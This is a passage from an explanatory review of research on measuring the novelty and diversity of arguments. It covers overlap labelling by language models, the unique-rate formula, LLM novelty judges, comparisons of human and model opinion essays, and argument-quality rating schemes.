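Bar-Haim and colleagues suggest using the unmatched arguments to detect novelty, but an argument can match no key point without being new. In their own example, the unmatched argument is that the world is overpopulated and cloning humans would make this worse, which is hardly original. The debater's list contained the points people were most likely to make, so an argument outside it is one the debater didn't expect or didn't have room for. Unmatched arguments were also shorter than the rest and had lower quality ratings,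 so some may be unclear.

The remaining 22.8 percent of arguments were ambiguous. One said that homeschooling lets parents with fringe views keep their children from hearing any others. More than 40 but less than 60 percent of annotators linked it to the point that nobody can regulate homeschools, and a share in the same range linked it to the point that parents aren't qualified teachers, but the argument goes beyond both points. Counting ambiguous arguments as new, along with clear mismatches, raises the share of new arguments from under 5 percent to more than 27 percent.

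The published dataset has a further bias against rare arguments. The researchers discarded the 135 of 378 key points that had fewer than three matching arguments. A model that produced one of these points would seem to have come up with something new.

Software for this kind of comparison also introduces errors. *Enhancing Argument Summarization* (2024) tested automatic measures of coverage on ArgKP data where the true coverage was 100 percent. The best measure gave 83 percent, and two common alternatives gave 66 and 60 percent. Someone who attributed the shortfall to new arguments would estimate that 17 to 40 percent were new when none were.

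### Pairwise overlap labels

Kim and colleagues dropped the fixed list and compared the arguments directly with one another. For each pair of arguments from the same debate, Gemini 3 Flash chose one of four labels. These examples are from the researchers' own checks:

- **Equivalent.** Two arguments about internet-connected devices both hold that manufacturers must build in security and be open about how they use data.
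- **Strong overlap.** Two arguments about seafood both want consumers to switch to species that fishing harms less, and one adds regulation and transparency.
- **Weak overlap.** One argument holds that a well-planned vegan diet is healthy for most people, depending on their circumstances, and another that differences between people make it unsuitable for some.
- **Different.** One argument calls emissions trading ineffective and unfair to developing countries, and another calls it the only feasible way to make large cuts in US emissions.

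The first two labels count as substantial overlap. To check whether people would apply the labels consistently, two of the researchers separately labelled 100 pairs. They chose the same label for 72 percent of the pairs and agreed on whether the overlap was substantial for 90 percent.

Some of this agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that. If *a* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. The researchers' kappa was 0.61 for the four labels and 0.80 for the two classes. For the two classes, observed agreement was 90 percent and chance would produce about 50 percent, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. The model gave the same exact label as one researcher on 69 percent of pairs and as the other on 63 percent, and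 it gave the same class as each of them on 93 percent.

The model is therefore about as reliable as a person at deciding whether two arguments substantially overlap, at least on these pairs. It is less clear whether its labels form consistent groups. If A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A should be equivalent to C, but the model gave that label in only 67.3 percent of such cases. It never labelled A and C unrelated, so the meaning seems to shift slightly with each step. Kim and colleagues form clusters by joining every pair with a substantial overlap, so two arguments can end up in the same cluster only because both substantially overlap with a third.

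Comparing arguments in pairs works well within one debate but is hard to extend to the whole record of past arguments. The researchers needed 294,765 judgements to compare the sub-arguments in 30 debates and put the cost at about $300. At that price, comparing a single argument with everything in args.me would cost nearly $400. Even if the model wrongly reported an overlap in only one comparison out of a thousand, it would find about 388 false precedents in args.me for a new argument.

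A practical search would use embeddings to draw up a shortlist, a language model to compare the arguments on it, and a person to read the apparent matches. The later steps would not recover any precedent that the embeddings missed.

### The unique rate

Once every pair has a label, researchers can calculate how varied a group of arguments is. The simplest measure is the share of arguments that overlap with no other in the group. This share tends to fall as the group grows, because each argument is compared with more others. Fifty essays will therefore usually look more repetitive than five, even if their writers are equally inventive.

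Kim and colleagues correct for this with the unique rate, which is the share of arguments expected to have no match in a random sample of fixed size. Let *G* be a group of |*G*| arguments, *m* the sample size, and *dᵢ* the number of other arguments in the group that substantially overlap with argument *i*. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The unique rate is

*Uₘ*(*G*) = (1 / |*G*|) × Σᵢ C(|*G*| − 1 − *dᵢ*, *m* − 1) / C(|*G*| − 1, *m* − 1).

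For each argument *i*, the denominator is the number of ways to choose the other *m* − 1 arguments in the sample, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose them so that none matches argument *i*. The fraction is the probability that argument *i* is unique in its sample, and the formula averages this probability over all the arguments.

For example, a set of five arguments about the Berlin car ban might include three (A, B and C) that say cars make the air unhealthy, so each of those matches the other two. D is about bus timetables and E is about shade, so neither has a match.

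A sample of five includes all five items, so A, B and C are never unique (C(2, 4) = 0), while D and E always are. The unique rate is 2/5, or 40 percent.

When A is in a sample of three, the other two items can be any of C(4, 2) = 6 pairs. Only one pair, D and E, contains no match for A, so A is unique with probability 1/6. B and C have the same probability. D and E are still always unique. The unique rate is (3 × 1/6 + 2) / 5 = 50 percent.

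The same five arguments therefore score 40 or 50 percent depending on the sample size, so two groups can be compared only at the same size. For main arguments, Kim and colleagues use a sample size of five, or the number of human writers if that is smaller. On this measure, the human writers' arguments were far more varied than the models'.

The unique rate depends on the judge's labels as well as the sample size. Suppose that A overlaps with B and B with C, but the judge decides that A and C do not overlap. A and C now have one match each, and three of the six possible pairs of companions for each exclude that match. Changing this one label raises the unique rate at sample size three to (1/2 + 1/6 + 1/2 + 2) / 5, or about 63 percent.

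The unique rate measures how much the members of a group repeat one another, so it can't show whether someone outside the group has already made an argument. The five writers could each make a different centuries-old argument and get a unique rate of 100 percent.

### New relative to the premise

The narrowest comparison is between a conclusion and its own premise. *Overview of the 2022 Validity and Novelty Prediction Shared Task* (Heinisch, Frank and colleagues, 2022) describes a public contest based on this comparison. Entrants received premises from Debatepedia, each with several possible conclusions, some original, some generated by language models and some taken from other arguments. Three annotators judged each conclusion for validity and novelty. A conclusion is valid if the premise justifies it, and novel if it contains related content that the premise doesn't state. A conclusion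 that restates the premise is therefore valid but not novel, and one that changes the subject isn't novel either.

Validity and novelty are in tension, since the safest way to write a valid conclusion is to repeat the premise. The organisers supplied 750 examples for training, 202 for development and 520 for testing. In the test set, 25 percent of the conclusions were both valid and novel.

Van der Meer, Reuver and colleagues (2022), who won the contest, report in *Will It Blend?* that only 18 of the 750 training examples, or 2.4 percent, had conclusions that were novel but not valid. The share was 22 percent in the development set and 18 percent in the final test. The entrants' programs thus had very few examples from which to learn what an unjustified leap looks like, and they misclassified many of these conclusions.

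Heinisch and colleagues scored the entries by macro F1, which averages performance over the categories, giving rare and common ones equal weight. Different teams had the best scores for validity (74.6) and novelty (70.0), and the best score for getting both right was only 45.2. The winners used GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, to judge validity, and a smaller model with further training to judge novelty. GPT-3 alone had the best validity score but scored only 46.1 for novelty. A program that also used a database of everyday knowledge had the best novelty score, perhaps because recognising what is new requires knowledge of what already follows from a premise.

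People, too, found novelty harder to judge than validity. All three annotators agreed on about two-thirds of the validity labels but only about half of the novelty labels. In the final test, they all agreed on 41 percent of the novelty labels.

The models in this contest are now old, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models could do. But distinguishing the two qualities is still useful, since an idea may look original only because nothing supports it.

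### Asking a model whether an idea is new

The easiest method is to ask a language model whether an idea is new, without comparing it to a corpus. Developers of systems that generate research ideas often do this. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it works.

The researchers took the correct answers from peer reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. A language model picked out the passages in which reviewers praised or disputed a paper's originality, and a human expert agreed with its reading of 94 percent of a sample of 50. A paper counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and its ratings were in the top tenth of its research area. The less novel papers met the opposite conditions. In a second test, the researchers paired the novel papers with ideas that Claude Sonnet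 4.5 had written in one attempt, which they assumed were less novel. A computer science professor compared 30 of these pairs without knowing which idea came from a model, and preferred the human one every time, including in the 25 pairs that the strongest model judge had got wrong.

The judges were six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all trained before the papers' submission deadline. When they judged human-written ideas one at a time with the researchers' standard prompt, their macro F1 scores ranged from 61 to 81 out of 100, although the ideas came from the top and bottom of the ratings.

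Small changes to the prompt greatly changed the results. One version said that conference reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another left out the reviewers and just asked which idea was novel. On the pairs with model-written ideas, this change cut GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50 percent, and reversed its verdict on 55.8 percent of the pairs. At least one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong, whether or not the labels are correct. The same edit could improve one judge's accuracy and reduce another's.

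Searching the literature helped little. Giving the judges five related abstracts raised accuracy for only some models, by at most 16 points, and sometimes lowered it. The researchers also built a judge on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches. It scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6, which had only the five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. More reasoning had small and mixed effects.

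Sternlicht and colleagues looked at ten cases in which the extra abstracts had turned a right answer into a wrong one. In one, the idea combined two known concepts, and the reviewers had found the combination novel. The judge also rated it novel until it was given papers on each concept separately, after which its output described the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". Rejecting every recombined argument because its parts are old is the same mistake. In another case, the judge correctly described an idea as a broad mix of known components, but rated it novel after the search.

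These tests involved research ideas, and the results may not carry over to public arguments. Scientific reviewers read widely in a narrow field and often state whether a contribution is new. Political debate has no similar source of labels, so a comparable benchmark would be harder to build. Some evidence also points the other way, since Saakyan and colleagues found that a language model's novelty ratings matched expert writers' preferences better than a word-overlap measure did.

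The instability is a reason to prefer narrower questions, such as whether two given arguments overlap. A model can answer that from the two texts alone, and Kim and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 93 percent of such pairs when it only had to decide whether the overlap was substantial. Judging whether an argument is new also requires knowledge of what everybody else has argued, and a model's answer may change with the wording of the question.

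## Human and model essays on the same questions

Kim and colleagues used their overlap labels to compare the arguments in human and model essays on the same questions. The human essays come from two American publications. Until 2018 the *New York Times* ran Room for Debate, in which editors put one question to several invited writers. *Boston Review* publishes forums in which commissioned writers reply to a lead essay. The researchers dropped debates whose answers change from year to year, which left 195 *Times* debates (1,039 essays) and 61 forums (448 essays). A typical *Times* essay has about 350 words and a typical forum reply about 1,150.

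Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Minimax M2.7) wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions, without web access. They were instructed to write as if on the day the debate appeared, without hindsight.

Each model received three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt contained only the debate question and basic instructions. For the *Times* debates, the researchers ran it as many times as there were human writers, each time from scratch, and picked one representative main argument per model. The diversified prompt asked for the whole set of essays at once and told the model to vary the stance, central claim and reasons as much as possible. The position-guided prompt gave the model one human writer's main argument, an anonymous biography and a tone, and asked for the essay this person would write.

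### What the models argue by default

Under the plain prompt, the models' main arguments usually overlapped with one another. In the *Times* debates, 65.3 percent of the human main arguments were unique, meaning they had no substantial overlap with any other in the sample, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. In the *Boston Review* forums, the rates were 78.6 percent for people and 18.4 percent for models, and the human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums.

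People had already given most of the models' shared answers. In the *Times* debates, 77 percent of the plain arguments substantially overlapped with at least one of the handful of human essays on the same question. A search of all public discourse would presumably find precedents for many of the rest.

The 3.4 percent describes each model's typical answer. The comparison counts every human writer but reduces a model's several attempts to one representative argument, so an unusual argument that appears in one of five attempts can drop out. A person who asks a chatbot for an essay once will usually get the typical answer, so the figure fairly describes ordinary use. It understates what a model produces over many attempts.

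The debate about cleanliness shows the pattern. The table lists some of the main arguments and how many human writers and how many models made each one.

| Main argument | Human writers (of 9) | Models, plain prompt (of 5) | Models, diversified prompt (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hygiene that prevents disease, but give up the anxious pursuit of total sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Teach and enforce hand washing, because it saves lives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
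| Social change in the 19th century started the obsession, and advertising keeps it going | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Standards of cleanliness differ between cultures, which causes misunderstandings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rigid control of suburban life is futile, because peace comes from accepting mess | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Religious purification is a search for the sacred, so psychology alone can't explain it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
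| The pursuit of sterility isolates people from one another | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Americans are not too clean, but inconsistent between private and public places | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All five models gave the same moderate answer, accepting a point from each side. They did much the same when asked what is lost and gained as Silicon Valley shapes Washington. All five plain answers opened with "While" and weighed better government services against a threat to democratic accountability.

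On the 97 *Times* questions with two clear sides, the plain model essays also took a strong position less often than the human essays did (63.4 percent against 76.1 percent). Model essays supported the proposition in 56.1 percent of cases, and human essays in 49.7 percent.

A balanced essay may contain several people's views, which would make the convergence less of a loss. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found something similar in question answering. Most of the apparent drop in diversity after a model was trained to be helpful came from removing irrelevant or unhelpful text and from combining into one longer answer what several answers had covered before training. Kim and colleagues extract one main argument per essay, so their comparison of main arguments doesn't count views an essay mentions in passing. Those views could still appear among the sub-arguments, but the models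 were much less varied than people there too.

### What happens when a model is asked for variety

The diversified prompt closed much of the gap in variety. When the researchers compared all the essays in a set, 61.9 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique. Gemini's rate was well above that, at 82 percent, and DeepSeek's was about the same, at 63 percent. Claude's was 58 percent, Minimax's 53 percent and GPT's 45 percent. The prompt also brought the models' support for the proposition down to the human level, but the models were still less likely than people to take a strong stance.

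Coverage, the share of the distinct human main arguments that a model also produced, ranged from 50 percent for Claude to 55 percent for Gemini. Gemini's arguments were far more varied, but they covered only slightly more of the human ones.

Pooling the five models raised coverage of the human arguments to 73.9 percent. If each model had missed a random half of them, the pool would have covered about 97 percent (1 − 0.5⁵), so the models must tend to miss the same ones. The pool covered 98.1 percent of the arguments made by several people, but only 67.8 percent of those made by a single writer. It also did better on questions with two sides (79.0 percent) than on open-ended ones (69.7 percent). In the *Boston Review* forums, pooled coverage was 63.1 percent.

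The arguments that models missed were often specific. In a debate on overcrowded national parks, one writer wanted higher entrance fees to reduce crowding and pay for overdue maintenance, and no model essay included this proposal. But models also missed a common explanation in a debate on the appeal of astrology, where two of the five writers argued that the human brain looks for patterns even where there are none. Any of these models could write an essay making that argument if asked. A missing argument is therefore evidence of what a model writes unprompted, but only weak evidence of what it can write.

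It is also hard to say whether covering half of the human arguments is a poor result, because the study has no second panel of writers for comparison. The published rates allow a rough guess. They average to 73.9 percent only if about four in five distinct human arguments were each made by only one writer. So only about one in five was made by more than one member of a panel, while a model's set of the same size reproduced half. But editors choose the members of a panel to differ from one another. Two panels chosen separately would probably share more, since both would include the obvious positions.

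### The arguments that match no human essay

Under the diversified prompt, between 40 and 52 percent of a model's main arguments in the *Times* debates overlapped with none of the human essays. In the *Boston Review* forums, the figure for all models together was 72 percent. These are the study's main candidates for new arguments, but an argument might be missing from the human essays because it is new, because the essays are few and short, or because it is so poor that no writer would bother with it.

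In the *Times* debates, 61.9 percent of the main arguments in human essays overlapped with no other human essay on the same question. That is a higher rate of unmatched arguments than the models', but it does not mean that most newspaper opinion pieces contain an argument never made before. The two rates are not exactly comparable, because a human essay has one fewer essay to match and the researchers count the models' arguments after grouping similar ones. Still, the models' rate is far too low to suggest unusual originality.

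Ecologists have a formula that makes the same point. They use it to estimate how much of a habitat's wildlife a sample has captured, and Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, apply it to claims in text written by models. If a sample has *n* items, with *f₁* kinds that appear once and *f₂* kinds that appear twice, the estimated probability that the next item belongs to a kind already seen is

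1 − (*f₁* / *n*) × (*n* − 1)*f₁* / ((*n* − 1)*f₁* + 2*f₂*).

Suppose a debate has five essays, two that make the same argument and three that each make a different one. Then *n* = 5, *f₁* = 3 and *f₂* = 1, and the formula gives 1 − 0.6 × 12/14, or about 49 percent. A sixth writer chosen in the same way would have roughly an even chance of making an argument that none of the first five made. The average *Times* debate has between five and six essays and a similar share of arguments that appear only once, so an unmatched rate of 40 to 52 percent is about what a few more human writers would have produced.

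The published examples of arguments that only models made also look familiar. In a debate on whether restaurants should put salt shakers on their tables, three of the five models argued for removing them so that people eat less sodium. None of the six human writers did, perhaps because the health argument seemed too obvious for an essay. On overcrowded parks, all five models argued for restricted access and reservation systems. None of the four human writers did, although several American parks already use these measures. When models from five companies all produce an argument that no human writer made, the most likely source is text that all of them were trained on.

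Some arguments count as unmatched only because the judge made a fine distinction between similar proposals. In a debate on whether federal money should rebuild coastal properties, one human writer proposed reducing subsidies and changing land-use rules to limit building in risky areas. All five models proposed phasing out rebuilding subsidies so that owners bear the risk of their location. The study lists the models' proposal as one that no human made, though many readers would call it a variation on the writer's.

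Arguments made by only one model are better candidates for new arguments. One is that the pursuit of sterility isolates people. Another, from the Silicon Valley debate, is that the industry's influence favours people who are good with technology and neglects vulnerable people who depend on services run by humans. Both are sensible, and no writer on the panel made either. But loneliness and digital exclusion are old worries, so these arguments apply known concerns to new cases and don't introduce a principle that changes what counts as a reason.

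Kim and colleagues measured the diversity of arguments but did not have human raters compare the quality or accuracy of common and unmatched ones, so whether the unmatched arguments are any good is an open question. The examples they print are coherent and defensible, though the researchers chose them as illustrations. On this evidence, most unmatched arguments are probably old ones that happened to be missing from five or six essays. A few could be arguments nobody has written down before, but finding them would take a search of a much larger reference corpus, followed by ratings from people who know the subject.

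### Supporting reasons

Kim and colleagues compared sub-arguments in 16 *Times* debates in which at least three people and all five models made the same main argument. They found that 41.0 percent of the human sub-arguments were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models' under the plain prompt and 22.9 percent under the diversified one. The gap in *Boston Review* was similar, with 42.2 percent for humans and 16.3 percent for models.

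These rates depend heavily on what counts as a match. If only equivalent arguments count, and strongly overlapping ones do not, 94.9 percent of the human sub-arguments are unique, compared with 60.6 percent of the plain models'. The gap is still over 30 points, but by this measure most of the models' reasons are closely related to one another and few are copies.

Telling the models who they were writing as did little to help. When all five received the same writer's claim, biography and tone, only 6.8 percent of their sub-arguments were unique. When one model received the profiles of different writers, an average of 18.4 percent were unique. The models' reasons overlapped with the human ones about as much with the profiles (42.9 percent) as without them (43.8 percent), so knowing a writer's claim and occupation was not enough to recover the writer's reasons.

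The models' reasons were also more general. One human writer cited Hurricane Sandy as evidence of too little investment in flood protection, and another cited the fact that over half of federal prisoners were serving time for drug offences. A typical model reason began with "Research indicates" but named no study, or recommended that crime laboratories be independent of the police. A language model identified these differences by comparing groups of sub-arguments, and for most of the comparison it was not told which ones came from people.

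The findings on generality and repetition partly overlap, because general reasons are more likely to match one another. A reason based on Hurricane Sandy can match only another reason about flooding, while a reason about balancing safety with fairness can match dozens. General reasons also suit many topics, much like the stock arguments that debaters prepare in advance.

In 26 debates with two sides, the researchers checked how often strongly worded essays on opposite sides shared a reason. The rate was 12.7 percent for models and 6.5 percent for people. In a debate on whether Western child labour standards should apply in developing countries, for example, model essays on both sides warned that a ban pushes children into more dangerous informal work. This is the familiar argument that bans create black markets, applied to child labour. The essay in favour used it to call for money for schools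 and families alongside the ban. If only equivalent reasons count as shared, however, the rates fall to 0.7 percent for models and 0.5 percent for people.

The models' essays may be more general partly because the models wrote from memory in one attempt, while human writers could look things up, draw on their own work experience and revise. Wright and colleagues found that models made a wider variety of claims when given web pages to work from, so a model with a search tool might also name the hurricane.

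The model essays also followed a more regular plan. In the *Times* debates, a paragraph that supported the main argument led straight to a proposal 29.4 percent of the time in plain model essays and 12.3 percent of the time in human ones. People were more likely to follow one supporting paragraph with another. The same difference appeared in *Boston Review*, but other patterns did not. For example, models spent fewer consecutive paragraphs on rebuttal than people did in the short essays, and more in the long ones. The paragraph labels are not very reliable. Two of the researchers assigned exactly the same roles to only 54 percent of a sample of paragraphs, and the model that labelled the rest matched their agreed answers on 51 percent. The large difference in how quickly essays reach a proposal is probably real, but small differences in structure may not be.

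### Editors, labels and training data

The comparison gives the human essays an advantage unrelated to creativity. An editor who invites six people to debate a question picks people who will disagree and, in effect, tells each of them which position to take. Under the plain prompt, each model answers without knowledge of the other answers. Five members of the public writing independently might also converge on moderation in hygiene. The diversified prompt allows a fairer comparison with an edited debate, because one model plans the whole set. Under that prompt, the human lead in variety is much smaller, and for two models it disappears, but the human and model essays still differ in which arguments they contain.

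Gemini 3 Flash did all the extraction and labelling, and it disagreed with each researcher about substantial overlap on 7 percent of the pairs they checked. If every error were a false match, a model's unique argument would still be labelled unique after four comparisons with probability 0.93⁴, or about 75 percent. The observed rate was 3.4 percent, so labelling errors would have to be far more common for model essays than for the checked pairs to explain the gap. Gemini 3 Flash also shows no consistent bias towards its own family, since Gemini had the most varied main arguments under the diversified prompt but the least distinctive sub-arguments under the plain one.

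The *Times* essays are old enough that the models may have trained on them. If so, a model could be remembering a human argument rather than reaching it on its own, which would inflate coverage. It is less clear why training on the essays would make five models agree on one answer. To check, the researchers looked separately at the six most recent *Boston Review* forums, from May 2025 to February 2026. In those forums, 84.0 percent of human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6 percent of the plain models', and the diversified prompt recovered 53.8 percent of the human arguments.

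Convergence persists on recent questions, but this check covers only six forums. All six appeared after Gemini's training data ended, but only one clearly appeared after GPT's ended and only one after Claude's. DeepSeek and Minimax do not disclose their cutoff dates. The models' unique rate on these six forums is about twice their rate on all 61, and their recovery rate is lower than the 63.1 percent for the full set. Memory may have helped the models a little on the older forums, or six forums may be too few to give a stable figure.

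One benefit of the *Times* essays' age is that no chatbot helped write them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tried to collect human answers online for a similar comparison, but did not use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Convergence in other kinds of writing

That attempt was part of a dispute over the best-known study of convergence. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto for a self-help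 page, word for word.

Schaeffer and colleagues objected that Jiang and colleagues had compared these figures with the wrong baseline, pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be dissimilar. Schaeffer's group instead used pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on the method, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the apparent convergence is therefore similarity that any two answers to the same request share, but not all of it, because the pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

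Counting ideas avoids the problem with embeddings. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. They also computed the effective number of ideas, exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the share of idea *i*. Two equally common ideas give 2, and a split of 90 to 10 percent gives about 1.4. Among answers that offered a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, although 14 comparisons appeared at least seven times in the whole set. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so without human answers we can't tell whether people's answers would be more varied. The debates that Kim and colleagues used include human answers, so their study is stronger evidence of convergence, though it covers far fewer kinds of request.

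Two other studies include a human comparison. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) measured how much of one set of human responses a second set of the same size would cover, a test the debate study lacked. The tasks were listing unusual uses for objects, naming unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. In each task, the second human set came close to about 89 percent of the first. Five open models, all much smaller than the leading ones, averaged 35 percent for the unusual uses and 47 percent for the fan fiction. They did worst on responses far from the centre of the human range, and adding more models helped less and less, much as pooling did in the debates. More random sampling let the models cover more of the human responses, but it also produced more text unlike anything the people had written.

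*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared teaching materials from six models with human ones. The models' mathematics problems were 41 to 112 percent more similar to one another than the human problems were, as measured by embeddings. For feedback on essays, the gap grew when the researchers masked superficial variation, which suggests that more of the models' variety than of the human variety was superficial. According to the survey *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), Moon and colleagues found in 2025 that as a collection of essays grows, the diversity added by each new essay falls faster for model-written essays than for human ones.

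Studies have also found that models give a limited range of viewpoints and factual answers. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, surveyed 1,208 people in the United States on 60 questions and scored how well eight models' answers represented the range of views. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer of the views in a crowd discussion after the user revealed their own belief. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that leading models often give only a small, standard selection from a large set of valid answers.

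Prompting for variety gives mixed results elsewhere too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model that it is a poet known for startling images. All five spread the answers' embeddings further apart, and under the most effective ones the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 to about 35 percent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. In *IDEAFix* (2026), better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas of different models stayed within a shared range.

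The main evidence in the other direction is that models' answers have become more varied over time. Wright and colleagues put 200 prompts on each of 155 topics to 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025, split the answers into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. The effective number of distinct claims rose substantially over three years in every model family except Qwen. Every system was still less diverse than the top 40 web pages for the same topic, and larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Because these are claims about the world, the result doesn't show that newer models' arguments are more varied, and the five models in the debate study converged even though they are newer still. But the increase does show that the narrow range of early chatbots was not a fixed property of the technology.

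## How quality ratings and training favour common arguments

Kim and colleagues measured how much arguments vary, but developers mostly measure how good each answer is and train models to raise that score. If the people and programs that rate answers score common arguments higher than unusual ones, training on their scores will make a model's arguments more common. Whether they do depends partly on the question they are asked about each text.

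### Fifteen dimensions of quality

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) reviews theories of good argument from Aristotle onwards and merges them into 15 dimensions, which many later studies use. Logical quality is how well the premises support the conclusion, rhetorical quality is how well the text persuades, and dialectical quality is how far it helps people settle a disagreement. Three annotators then read 320 short texts from a debate website, ten for each side of 16 issues, and scored each text from 1 to 3 on every dimension.

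The last column of the table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same zero point and maximum as Cohen's kappa.

| Dimension | What a good text does | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Cogency** (logic) | Gives acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises | 0.44 |
| Local acceptability | Uses premises that are worth believing | 0.46 |
| Local relevance | Uses premises that bear on the conclusion | 0.47 |
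| Local sufficiency | Gives enough support to make the conclusion rational | 0.44 |
| **Effectiveness** (rhetoric) | Persuades its audience or strengthens their agreement | 0.45 |
| Credibility | Makes its author worthy of belief | 0.37 |
| Emotional appeal | Stirs emotions that open the audience to the argument | 0.26 |
| Clarity | Uses correct, unambiguous and simple language | 0.35 |
| Appropriateness | Suits its language to the issue | 0.36 |
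| Arrangement | Puts issue, arguments and conclusion in the right order | 0.39 |
| **Reasonableness** (dialectic) | Helps resolve the issue in a way the audience accepts | 0.50 |
| Global acceptability | Offers arguments the audience thinks worth considering | 0.44 |
| Global relevance | Helps people reach a final conclusion | 0.42 |
| Global sufficiency | Answers the objections one could expect | 0.27 |
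| **Overall quality** | | 0.51 |

These values are modest, and they come from whichever two annotators agreed most. All three annotators gave the same score to between 17 and 45 percent of the texts, depending on the dimension. In a pilot with simpler guidelines, agreement among seven annotators never exceeded 0.22.

None of the 15 dimensions measures newness. Global relevance comes closest, because an argument the audience has already considered does little to settle the issue. But the definition doesn't mention what the audience already knows. A new fact can still raise an argument's score indirectly. For example, the figure for Oslo's traffic could turn an unsupported claim about car bans into a sufficient argument.

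An argument that relies on a new principle could easily lose points for acceptability. A Berliner who has driven into the centre for thirty years may well reject the court's premise that nobody has a right to keep a street open to cars, and an annotator with this audience in mind would mark the text down. The annotator would have no such reason to mark down "Traffic makes the air dirty."

Overall quality correlated strongly with reasonableness (0.86), cogency (0.84) and effectiveness (0.81), so a text that much of its audience won't accept is unlikely to score high overall.

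Some measures outside the scheme favour common arguments by design. Wachsmuth and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to score arguments by prominence and object that popularity often has little to do with merit. But one of their own earlier measures adapts PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links. It scores an argument by how other arguments refer to its premises, so an argument from a premise nobody has used before would have no references to raise its score.

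### Crowd rankings

Scoring a text on 15 dimensions is slow, so other researchers ask one simple question. Habernal and Gurevych had crowd workers judge which of two arguments was more convincing, then used the answers to rank the 25 to 35 arguments on each side of an issue. IBM researchers asked which arguments people would recommend to a friend for a speech. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) reports that average agreement on that question was only 0.12, which the IBM researchers attributed to the question being subjective.

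Agreement is somewhat better when crowd workers follow simplified guidelines based on the 2017 scheme and score only cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) reports agreement of up to 0.55 among crowd workers. Agreement between crowd workers and experts reached 0.53 for posts from question-and-answer forums but only 0.21 for posts from debate forums. One annotator missed the irony in an argument and rated the argument very weak, while another thought the irony made it highly effective.

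Researchers often turn pairwise choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument *i* a strength *sᵢ* and assumes that a rater picks *i* over *j* with probability *sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*). An argument three times as strong as another should therefore win 75 percent of their comparisons. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) applies this approach with language models as the raters. They compare only arguments on the same topic, and judge logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality separately.

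Most reward models use the same formula. The reward *r* is the logarithm of the strength, so a rater picks *i* over *j* with probability 1 / (1 + e^(*rⱼ* − *rᵢ*)). An answer that scores one point higher should win 73 percent of the time.

Newness can influence these choices, since a rater who is tired of an argument may pick the other one, but the data record only which text the rater picked. In *Let's discuss! Quality Dimensions and Annotated Datasets for Computational Argument Quality Assessment*, Ivanova, Huber and Niklaus (2024) reviewed 32 datasets and added sentiment, objectivity, impact and strength to the 2017 scheme, but not newness. They classed IBM's question about recommending an argument to a friend as a measure of global relevance.

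### Deliberation and creativity

Researchers who study political deliberation rate how people conduct a discussion. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) added seven norms from this field to the 2017 scheme and used the combined scheme to sort 103 datasets. The norms are that participants give reasons, respond to one another, have an equal chance to take part, stay civil, consider the common good, work towards a decision all can accept, and can use other forms of communication such as storytelling.

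None of the norms requires anyone to add a point that others haven't made. A group that politely justified and discussed the same three reasons throughout could score well on most of them. Romberg and colleagues' scheme has no category for novelty, although they cite the 2022 contest in which annotators judged whether a conclusion went beyond its premise.

The categories are also hard to apply. When three of the researchers sorted the datasets from ten papers, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) averaged 0.52 across all 23 categories. It was 0.70 for whether a dataset measured deliberative norms.

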